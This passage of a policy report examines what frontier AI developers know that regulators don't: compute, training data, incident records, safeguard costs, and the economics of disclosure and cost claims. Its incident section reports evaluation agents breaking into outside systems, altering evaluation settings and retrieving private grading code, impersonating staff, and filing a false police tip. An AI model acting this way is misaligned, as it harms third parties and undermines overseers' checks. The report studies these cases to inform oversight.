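The latest edition of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had published on its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed on 89 percent of them. The companies then saw their draft scores, and their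 replies raised the average by nearly 10 points, so a score partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies did worst on the questions about what went into the model, where Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points.

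The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable because the researchers kept only 9 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which came last. The drop in participation is better evidence of a retreat. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. A few companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its model's training compute (6 × 10²³ operations) and an estimate of the electricity used, but in 2025 it published neither.

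The index covers only what is public, so a company could score zero and still tell a regulator everything. Some information that looks withheld is just hard to find. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search for the six companies that had not reported. For each company, the agent found extra material on an average of 13 of the 100 questions and missed material that the human team found on an average of 8. A regulator with a good search tool could recover some information without any new law. However, the agent also returned irrelevant documents, which an expert had to sort through.

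Bengio and colleagues list developers' incentive to keep important information proprietary as an institutional obstacle to managing risk. The obstacle is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders learn about a public product from its users, researchers and rivals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use gives outsiders none of this information, so regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing begins.

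### Compute

Most legal thresholds are based on compute, the computing power used to develop a model. A developer knows this figure from its own logs and bills, and a cloud company that rents it the chips knows much of this too. In the index, 9 of the 13 companies named their compute provider, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run used. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine questions about compute. Wan and colleagues observed that developers were most secretive about the models that had probably used the most compute.

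Epoch AI tries to fill this gap with estimates, and its *Estimation* describes three methods. The preferred one is to count the operations. Running the model on one token takes about two operations for each parameter, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more, so total compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. SmolLM3's published figures of 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens give about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Outsiders can do this calculation only when the developer has published both numbers.

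The second method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and each chip's top speed, then reducing the result because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Leaked figures, repeated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, these figures give between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's line.

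The narrow range is misleading because the whole calculation rests on the leak. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. Nine times out of ten, the true figure should fall within a factor of 3 of the estimate in the best grade, 10 in the middle grade, and 31 in the lowest, where Epoch puts GPT-4. For an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the lowest grade gives a range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, which extends from well below the European threshold to above the 10²⁶ operations in California's law.

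When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute and scores are both public. This works best for models trained with similar efficiency. If a developer finds a way to reach the same score with less compute, the method will overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI has also used scores to find candidates for its list of models above 10²⁵ operations when developers had published too little for a direct estimate.

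Better physical evidence helps, but it still leaves a wide range of possible costs. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and another group's estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 chips and the training run at 90 to 165 days. The low values together give 86 million chip-hours and the high values 396 million. At the rental prices Epoch AI assumed, $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, the run could have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The realistic range is somewhat narrower, since the estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all too low.

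The hardware method is less exact for recent training methods. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time producing attempts. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a developer used for reinforcement learning could still be wrong about the compute by a factor of four. Outsiders, like the drafters, must also decide what to count. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

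Estimates of a whole company's computing power are sometimes better, because companies publish totals for other reasons. OpenAI disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI did this by working out which chips Nvidia was selling each year and how much power each one needs. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI could only place the figure between 1 million and 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

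Securities law has revealed more about developers' spending than any AI law. Until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, estimates of its costs came from press reports. Epoch AI, for example, relied on The Information for the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training models in 2025. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Anthropic filed in October, and *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its spending for the first six months of the year. A week later Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results, as *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported. From these results, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) put spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly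 $10 billion for that quarter alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. The amended filing also disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

A company may leave information out of a filing because it isn't ready. In the week between the two filings, some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a company could hardly prepare full accounts to that standard in 26 days. He predicted that the next amendment would include them, and it did.

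A company's total spending doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. Outside estimates are good enough to follow trends and to tell a very large model from a small one, but not to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Lawmakers choosing a threshold also have to rely on projections built from these estimates, which vary in quality, to judge how many models it would cover. Epoch AI, for example, projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

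### Training data

The developer holds the training data, or at least a list of where it came from, and the companies that sold or licensed some of it know what they supplied. Developers publish less about this data than about any other area. In the index, companies earned 31 percent of the points for explaining how they had acquired the data and 15 percent for describing its properties, such as size, languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 earned no points for describing its properties. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although the press has reported many licensing deals between developers and publishers.

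Information about training data helps rule-writers judge whether the developer had the right to use the material, and whether it includes people's private data or anything that would help someone build a weapon. It also affects how far they can trust test results, because test questions can leak into the data. None of the 13 companies in the index had published a figure for how much its training data overlapped with test questions, so a regulator who sees a high score on a safety test cannot tell whether the model was trained on the questions.

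Outsiders have few ways to find out what a model was trained on. If a model reproduces a long passage when prompted, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, but failure to reproduce it doesn't show that it was absent. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that statistical tests for whether a model has seen a given text barely beat random guessing in most settings. The size of a dataset is a little easier to estimate, since anyone who knows a model's training compute and number of parameters can work it out from Epoch AI's formula, but the leading developers usually withhold those figures too.

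Lawsuits have revealed more. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, a federal judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The case made public facts about the company's data that it had not volunteered, but it also gave other developers a reason to disclose less.

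### Incident records

An incident record is a developer's internal log of safety failures and near misses. A rule-writer would use it to learn which failures are common, which safeguards stopped them, and which events are serious enough to report. Outsiders usually find out about an incident only if it reaches someone else's computers, as several did in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that trained SmolLM3. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page on the company's governance, links to the Guardian's story of 22 July, whose headline attributed the account to OpenAI. The evaluation organisation METR published a brief independent investigation in August. In November, Mowshowitz quoted an OpenAI account of a related episode on 19 July, in which five agents gained access to OpenAI's own research computers,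 changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed this second episode, whereas Hugging Face could notice an intruder in its own systems.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. In August CNN reported that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing, and in September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered those of three. Four developers acknowledged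 the same kind of failure within about two months. The public record does not show whether their tests happened to go wrong at about the same time, or whether the first admission led the others to search their logs or publish what they already knew.

The longest delay was in a less dramatic case. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one July case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune and the Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

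The delay had two parts. Anthropic first failed to notice the tip, then noticed it and stayed silent. The company could not report the tip before noticing it, but it could easily have known sooner, because a developer can log everything its model does on the web. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would shorten only the second part of the delay, and shortening the first would require a duty to look for incidents.

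Organisations other than developers also hold these records. In a July test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October. Epoch AI was itself the target of three incidents in October, which it made public in November. AI agents had probed its website and impersonated its staff. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the agents came from an alignment evaluation that involved another organisation, Trajectory Labs, and they reached no private data.

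Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from any of this, because they do not know how many tests developers ran or how many near misses went undisclosed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that documented reports of AI incidents were increasing, but such a count rises when models fail more often, when more people use them, and when companies become more willing to disclose failures. Published incidents are therefore a minimum. They are probably also a poor sample, since outsiders are least likely to hear about failures that a company catches on its own network, where a safeguard worked.

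### Safeguard costs

To judge whether a safety requirement is worthwhile, lawmakers need to know how much computing power and staff time it takes, how much delay it causes, and how much less useful it makes the AI system. Usually only the developer has these figures.

The best published figures come from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In January 2025 it reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests it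 refused by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later Anthropic reported on a new version, Constitutional Classifiers++. A check that uses little computing power now screens every exchange by reading the main model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic put the extra computing power at about 1 percent and the refusal rate on ordinary requests at 0.05 percent. A legislator who relied on the 2025 figure in 2026 would have overstated the extra computing power more than twentyfold. So a rule that depends on whether a safeguard is affordable needs a way to get new figures, because a developer may honestly quote one that is out of date.

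These figures cover one safeguard at one company, and Anthropic released them in papers presenting the method as a success. A safeguard that proved too burdensome to use would be less likely to appear in a paper. The figures also leave out the researchers' time, any delay to a product, and customers who left after a wrong refusal. Outsiders can measure a few of a safeguard's drawbacks themselves, by sending a public model a large set of harmless requests and counting the wrong refusals, or by adding a classifier to an open-weight model and timing it. They cannot reproduce the mix of requests a developer receives, which determines how often a compute-heavy check has to run.

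Nobody outside the leading developers knows what share of their compute goes to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of future AI systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it. The promise is still the closest thing to a public figure from a leading developer, and outsiders could not check it while it was in force. The Transparency Index includes a question on how companies divide compute among the teams building a model. IBM, Writer and the Chinese company DeepSeek answered it, but a division by team doesn't show how much goes to safety. IBM gave the most detailed account of costs in the index, splitting the $10 million cost of a model into $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for trial runs, the final pre-training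 run and later training, with no separate figure for safety.

Part of the problem is that there is no agreement on what such a figure should count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a test of hacking ability is useful to both safety and marketing teams. A developer could therefore report a large or a small share from the same logs. Some trade-offs are also poorly measured across the field. The AI Index noted research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, but found no framework for weighing one against the other. Mandatory publication would reveal little about these trade-offs, because developers may not have the answer themselves.

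Mowshowitz, who has written about AI safety for years, thought Anthropic's filing for investors played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce them.

### The reasons for silence

Developers give four main reasons for withholding information: competition, theft, misuse and copyright suits. Each is a good reason to withhold some items but a poor reason to withhold others.

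Competition is a strong reason for developers to keep their plans secret. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that details of how a developer divides its compute could tell rivals about a new model long before its release. News that a company had moved much of its compute to internal research could also push the others to hurry. Competition is also a strong reason to withhold the exact mixture of training data, which takes many trials to find. The reason weakens with time. A rival would gain little today from knowing how many operations GPT-4 took to train, so competition justifies delaying the disclosure of compute figures better than it justifies never disclosing them. It is weakest as a reason to withhold incidents, since a rival gains little commercially from learning that a test went wrong.

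Wan and colleagues argue that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM earned every point on the questions about what went into its model while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none. This comparison is limited evidence, because IBM had less to lose by disclosing. It sells to businesses that want documentation, and its $10 million model was not competing to be the most capable in the world. But scores also differ widely among companies that compete directly. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, even though they let anyone download their models.

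The risk of theft is a good reason for a company to hide the details of how it protects its model's parameters, because anyone who copies the parameters has the model. It does not justify saying nothing about security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections in general terms, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to answer other questions. Knowing the total compute of a finished model or the cost of a classifier would not help a thief.

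The risk of misuse is the best reason for keeping private how safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could also use a description of its monitoring to evade it. The same concern applies to the details of an incident that exposed a weakness, until someone fixes the weakness. It does not apply to the fact that an incident happened, or to the resources a safeguard requires. Anthropic, for example, reported that its classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run its model, and this did not make them easier to beat.

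Copyright suits give developers a strong motive to hide where their data came from, as the $1.5 billion settlement shows. But this secrecy protects the company from people who may have a valid claim against it, whereas secrecy about security or safeguards can also protect the public. The risk of copyright suits is not a reason to withhold information about compute, incidents or costs.

Developers mention reputation and liability less often than their other reasons for withholding information, though these two probably explain more of the silence about incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about their models' abilities than about the models' risks because reporting a risk can invite lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of disclosure fully removes this worry, since even a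 regulator who reads a confidential report may dislike what it describes.

For most of the other worries, they propose giving the public summaries, such as the kinds of task that a company gives its internal models, and giving regulators and trusted auditors the details in confidence. Some facts would become public after a delay. Developers already release internal measurements when they choose to. Anthropic, for example, announced that its staff had reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from one of its models before its general release. Confidential reporting would address most of the concerns about competition, theft and misuse, provided that the regulator can keep the details secret. Developers would still fear copyright suits, but confidential reporting would add little to that risk because a court can already order them to hand over their data records. Keeping these records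 secret mainly protects developers from claimants who do not yet know that they have a case.

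## How private knowledge gives a developer leverage over a rule

A developer can change which rules a regulator adopts by withholding information, even without lying or arguing. In an invented example, a regulator is deciding whether to require a safeguard that would prevent harm worth 10. The safeguard would cost the developer either 2 or 20, and only the developer knows which. The regulator considers the two equally likely, so she expects a cost of 11 and a net loss of 1, and does not require the safeguard.

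If the regulator knew the cost, she would require the safeguard when it cost 2, for a net gain of 8, and would not when it cost 20. The two costs are equally likely, so knowing the cost would be worth 4 to her on average. When the true cost is 2, the developer saves 2 by keeping quiet and the public suffers harm worth 10.

The developer has this leverage because the regulator does nothing when she is unsure of the safeguard's cost. If the harm were worth 12, she would expect a net gain of 1 and require the safeguard without knowing its cost. Learning the cost would still be worth 4 to her on average, but a developer facing a cost of 20 would lose from her not knowing and would want to tell her.

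### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the harm is again worth 10, and the developer tells the regulator, without evidence, that the safeguard costs 20. If that persuaded her to drop the requirement, a developer whose cost was 2 would tell her the same thing. She knows this, so her estimate of the cost stays at 11. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and that the listener cannot check. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the general result: when the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts are, as the developer does when the choice is whether to require a safeguard, no message can inform the listener.

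People can share some private information when their interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows something the listener does not, and who wants a somewhat different decision from the one the listener would choose. It proves that the speaker will report only the range in which the truth lies, and that under certain conditions the reports become more informative as the two parties' preferences move closer.

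In the standard example, a safeguard's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants to set the leniency of a rule equal to the cost, and the developer wants it 0.1 more lenient than that. The developer can credibly convey only whether the cost is below or above 0.3. The regulator then sets the leniency at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose cost is exactly 0.3 wants a leniency of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so developers with lower costs prefer 0.15 and those with higher costs prefer 0.65. If the regulator acted on any finer report, some developers would gain by exaggerating. If the developer wants the rule to be at least 0.25 more lenient than the regulator does, it can credibly convey nothing about the cost. A developer that accepts a rule and wants it slightly looser is therefore worth hearing on whether a safeguard's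 cost is low or high, but not on the exact figure.

A regulator can sometimes believe a developer even when what the developer wants does not depend on the facts. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, showed that such a speaker gains credibility by blurring the information that would serve it best. Every message it sends must leave it equally well off, since otherwise it would always send the one that benefited it most. In the simplest case, a regulator has already decided to require one of two safeguards that the developer finds equally burdensome. The developer loses nothing by telling her which one works better, so she can trust its engineers' advice on which safeguard to choose more than their advice on whether to require one.

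Penalties for lying also make statements more informative. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the case between cheap talk and fully checkable facts, where a speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. Speakers still exaggerate and listeners allow for it, but most statements convey some information. In the worked example, a developer whose true cost is 2 saves 2 by claiming 20. If the regulator would catch one such lie in twenty, the fine has to exceed 40 to remove the temptation. If she would catch half of them, it only has to exceed 4. To catch any, she needs access to evidence and someone able to examine it.

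### A figure and someone to read it

Suppose a law now makes the developer hand over its cost records. The records may be hard to interpret. For example, they could include chips that the developer would have bought anyway, or leave out the weeks that engineers spent adjusting the safeguard. Let q be the probability that the regulator misreads them, mistaking a low cost for a high one or the reverse.

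When the true cost is 2, she requires the safeguard with probability 1 − q and gains 8. When it is 20, she wrongly requires the safeguard with probability q and loses 10. Her average gain is

½ × 8 × (1 − q) − ½ × 10 × q = 4 − 9q.

If the regulator misreads one set of records in ten, the gain falls from 4 to 3.1. If she misreads one in four, it falls to 1.75. The gain reaches zero at an error rate of q = 4/9, and beyond that point she would do better to ignore the records and leave the safeguard optional. The developer would then keep all its leverage even though it had obeyed the disclosure law.

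To gain much, a regulator therefore needs both disclosure and the skill to interpret it. In this example, a regulator with excellent engineers but no figures gains nothing. One who has the figures but misreads them 40 percent of the time gains only 0.4. Hiring staff who cut the error rate to 10 percent raises her gain by 2.7, to 3.1. The argument that disclosure is pointless because regulators could not understand it is thus partly right, but it is equally an argument for hiring people who can.

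The exception is a cost that the regulator can measure herself. For example, she could time a classifier on an open-weight model without any disclosure from the developer. The formula still applies if q is now the chance that her measurement points to the wrong figure. She gains as long as she is right more than five times in nine. A rough measurement of her own can therefore be more useful than a precise figure she cannot check. It also makes the developer's statements more believable, because she might catch a false one.

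### Why volunteers leave gaps

Outsiders might expect competition to bring the facts out without any law, because developers with good safety records would publish them and everyone would assume the worst about the rest. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this unravelling argument in 1981. Unlike cheap talk, it applies to facts the listener can verify, so a developer can stay silent but cannot lie.

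Suppose the quality of developers' safety records is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer wants outsiders to rate its record as highly as possible. If all of them stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, and every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

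Full disclosure depends on publication being free. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost c, so that a developer with quality x gets x − c by publishing. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every developer below some threshold t stays silent. Outsiders then assume that a silent developer has quality t/2, the average below the threshold. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent. With a cost of 0.3, the bottom three-fifths do, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes.

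The disclosure cost c can include more than the expense of writing a report. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows. That covers losing an advantage to a rival, being sued, or losing a customer. Outsiders see only that a developer is silent, which proves neither that its record is bad nor that it has a valuable secret. When c is 0.3, a developer at 0.55 stays silent although its record is better than that of more than half the field, and fear of a lawsuit can raise c as much as a valuable secret can.

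Developers also have less reason to publish a figure that would be vague. According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia showed in 1990 that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because outsiders then react more strongly to silence. Vague measures should have the opposite effect. If nobody agrees on what counts as spending on safety, a developer gets little credit for publishing a good figure and loses little by withholding a bad one.

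Developers may also be silent because they have nothing to report, a possibility Dye examined in 1985. Suppose only half of developers have measured their record, publishing is free, and outsiders cannot tell who has measured. Developers that have measured a quality below about 0.41 can then stay silent, because outsiders will think they may not have looked. This suggests another reason to require developers to look for incidents, since those that must measure can no longer hide among those that have not.

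Confidential reporting to a regulator lowers c, because rivals, claimants and customers do not see the report. If it reduced c from 0.3 to 0.05, the silent share would fall from 60 percent to 10 percent. But the developers still silent would be those with the worst records, so a voluntary scheme, even a confidential one, is least likely to reach the companies that a regulator most needs to hear from.

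Information about costs creates a further difficulty, because a low cost pleases customers but weakens any argument that a safeguard is too expensive to require. Anthropic had a reason to tell customers about the small cost of its newer classifiers, but a developer has less reason to publish the cost of a low-cost safeguard that it would rather not adopt. Regulators can partly overcome this by changing what happens when a developer stays silent. In the worked example, a rule that required the safeguard unless the developer proved a cost above 10 would lead the developer with a cost of 20 to produce its records and the one with a cost of 2 to comply. The regulator would gain 4 on average, as much as from compulsory disclosure. But if an honest developer cannot document its costs, or the regulator misreads the proof, the regulator imposes a safeguard that does more harm than good.

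### How cost forecasts have turned out

If this reasoning is right, firms that oppose a rule are likely to overstate its cost. AI rules are too new to test this, but American environmental and workplace rules have a long record. Since 1981 US agencies have had to forecast the costs and benefits of major rules, and researchers have occasionally checked what the rules actually cost.

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. But for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of the cost per unit, such as a tonne of pollution or a single factory, were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high.

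Total costs came out below the agencies' forecasts mainly because the rules achieved less than expected. OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens cost industry far less than forecast, largely because many plants did not fully comply. For the ovens that did comply, compliance cost more than OSHA had predicted. A total below the forecast is therefore weak evidence that a rule was a bargain, since the public may also have received less protection.

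The comparison tested the agencies' forecasts, not what firms had told the agencies, but the two are hard to separate. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version that covered 25 rules, describes how industry supplies most of the data behind an agency's figures, directly or indirectly. For a rule on pulp and paper mills, the EPA sought the cooperation of the main trade association. The EPA's contractors often hire industry experts, many of them former employees, to make the estimates. If firms exaggerate, some of the exaggeration can pass into the official forecast.

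Fewer studies have examined firms' own forecasts, which do run higher. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten earlier surveys. In one from 1980, the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared industry and EPA forecasts for the same five rules. Industry overestimated capital costs for four of the rules, and the EPA did so for three. A 2002 survey of fuel and vehicle rules found that the EPA had predicted price increases more accurately than industry had. The economist Hart Hodges reported in 1997 that forecasts for all 12 rules he studied had been too high, 11 of them by more than double. In some of these cases, however, he compared an early forecast with a later one instead of the actual cost.

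The best-known gap between predicted costs and later prices concerns sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Before Congress limited emissions from power stations in 1990, industry estimates of the cost of cutting them ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton traded for about $75 in 1997 and $150 in early 1999. Part of the gap came from developments that nobody in the industry had concealed. Railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Filtering equipment removed about 95 percent of the gas instead of the expected 80 to 85 percent. Plant operators also found they could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal in older boilers, while analysts had expected a limit of about 5 percent.

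### Forecasts that run high without exaggeration

Harrington and colleagues found that unexpected innovation explained many of the high forecasts. In one early case, officials estimated that a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows. Firms may also give a high figure because they do not want to spend time and money working out the cheapest way to comply with a proposal that may change, so they quote the price of equipment already on the market. Agencies also have a reason to estimate high, because a court may overturn a rule if they have underestimated its cost.

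Delay can have the same effect. When firms protest that a rule would ruin them and the agency postpones it, the firms gain time to find cheaper methods. The rule then costs less than originally estimated, although the estimate might have been about right if the agency had acted at once.

An agency is also more likely to correct a cost forecast that is too low than one that is too high, because firms complain about underestimates but have no reason to mention overestimates. Harrington and colleagues thought that OSHA would probably have noticed the mistake behind its high forecast for a formaldehyde rule if the mistake had made the rule look too cheap. Private knowledge gives firms leverage even if they say nothing false, because they can see errors in both directions and point out only those that hurt them. A developer that comments on a draft AI rule is in the same position.

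Simpson questions whether the record shows any bias. A few extremely expensive rules can pull up the average cost. Suppose nine rules cost 5 each and a tenth costs 55. The average is 10, so an agency that forecast 10 for each would be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. The ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the best forecast is 100. That is twice the first figure and two-thirds of the second, so the average ratio is 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased.

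Simpson ran a test that avoids both problems on the 18 rules with usable figures, and the data were consistent with unbiased forecasts. Only one of the 18 was an EPA rule, and the sample was not random, so the result is a reason for caution more than proof of accuracy. Individual forecasts were often far off, ranging from about a fifth of the later estimate to 11 times it.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), by economists at the EPA and the research institute Resources for the Future, reached a similar conclusion after examining 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the rules, firms complied differently than the agency had expected. For example, car makers reformulated their paints instead of installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes. The EPA had probably overestimated the unit cost of four rules, at least for some firms,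 and underestimated it for at least two. The reviewers could not determine whether the EPA generally overestimated costs, and their data did not allow them to test whether anyone had deliberately skewed the figures.

Another way to check firms' claims is to compare them with what the firms tell other audiences. The law professor James Coleman compared oil companies' comments to the EPA on a rule requiring renewable fuel with what the same companies told investors that year. *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), his summary of the work, describes companies that predicted more harm from the rule in their comments to the EPA than in their statements to shareholders. In *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (2017), Coleman suggests that environmental regulators should monitor securities filings. The comparison does not show which account was accurate, since companies also have reasons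 to reassure investors. According to Fraas and colleagues, the EPA had probably underestimated the costs of the expanded version of this programme, because it expected a new kind of ethanol that producers never managed to make at commercial scale.

A regulator could not correct for exaggerated costs by halving every figure she received, because firms that expected this would double theirs and honest firms would suffer. The direction of the bias also depends on what the firm wants. DuPont, which owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. Harrington and colleagues note that such a firm would have reason to understate the cost of a rule. They also cite Evan Kwerel's 1977 argument that the form of a rule matters. Firms that expect a pollution fee gain by understating cleanup costs, so that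 the regulator sets a low fee, while firms that expect a limited number of tradable permits gain by overstating those costs, so that she issues more. Kwerel showed that she can combine the two so that firms have no reason to misreport.

A developer that asks for a rule may expect to meet it more cheaply than its competitors can. A regulator then has as much reason to doubt an unsupported claim that the rule is affordable as to doubt a claim that it is ruinous.

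## What developers' objections to outside rules rest on

Leading developers have put their objections in writing, in letters to legislators and in policy papers, so anyone can check what each objection depends on. This section covers documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta dated July 2024 to November 2026. It asks the report's two opening questions about each reason a developer gave for keeping outsiders from writing, applying or checking a rule. Would the reason still hold if the regulator had the developer's documents, and would it still hold if she hired its engineers? A reason that holds in both cases rests on something the developer doesn't know either, or on something other than knowledge.

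### Anthropic and California's bill

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing its models and preventing catastrophes. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on the plans, and the state could have sued a developer before any harm occurred if its plan fell short.

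In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own, but it wanted each company to decide what went into its plan. Under its proposal, the state would punish lies about the plans, and after a catastrophe the quality of a developer's plan would be a factor in whether the developer was liable.

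One of Anthropic's complaints was that the state agencies "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models". This objection rests on know-how, because the agencies could have gained that experience by hiring people who had it but not by obtaining documents. The Frontier Model Division did not yet exist, and its experience would have depended on whom it hired. The Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner, who would also have gained powers, had no such experience, but they routinely enforce laws in fields they have never worked in. The concern was reasonable, since a state would have struggled to match developers' pay. However, Anthropic asked the legislature to delete the division, not to give it a larger recruitment budget.

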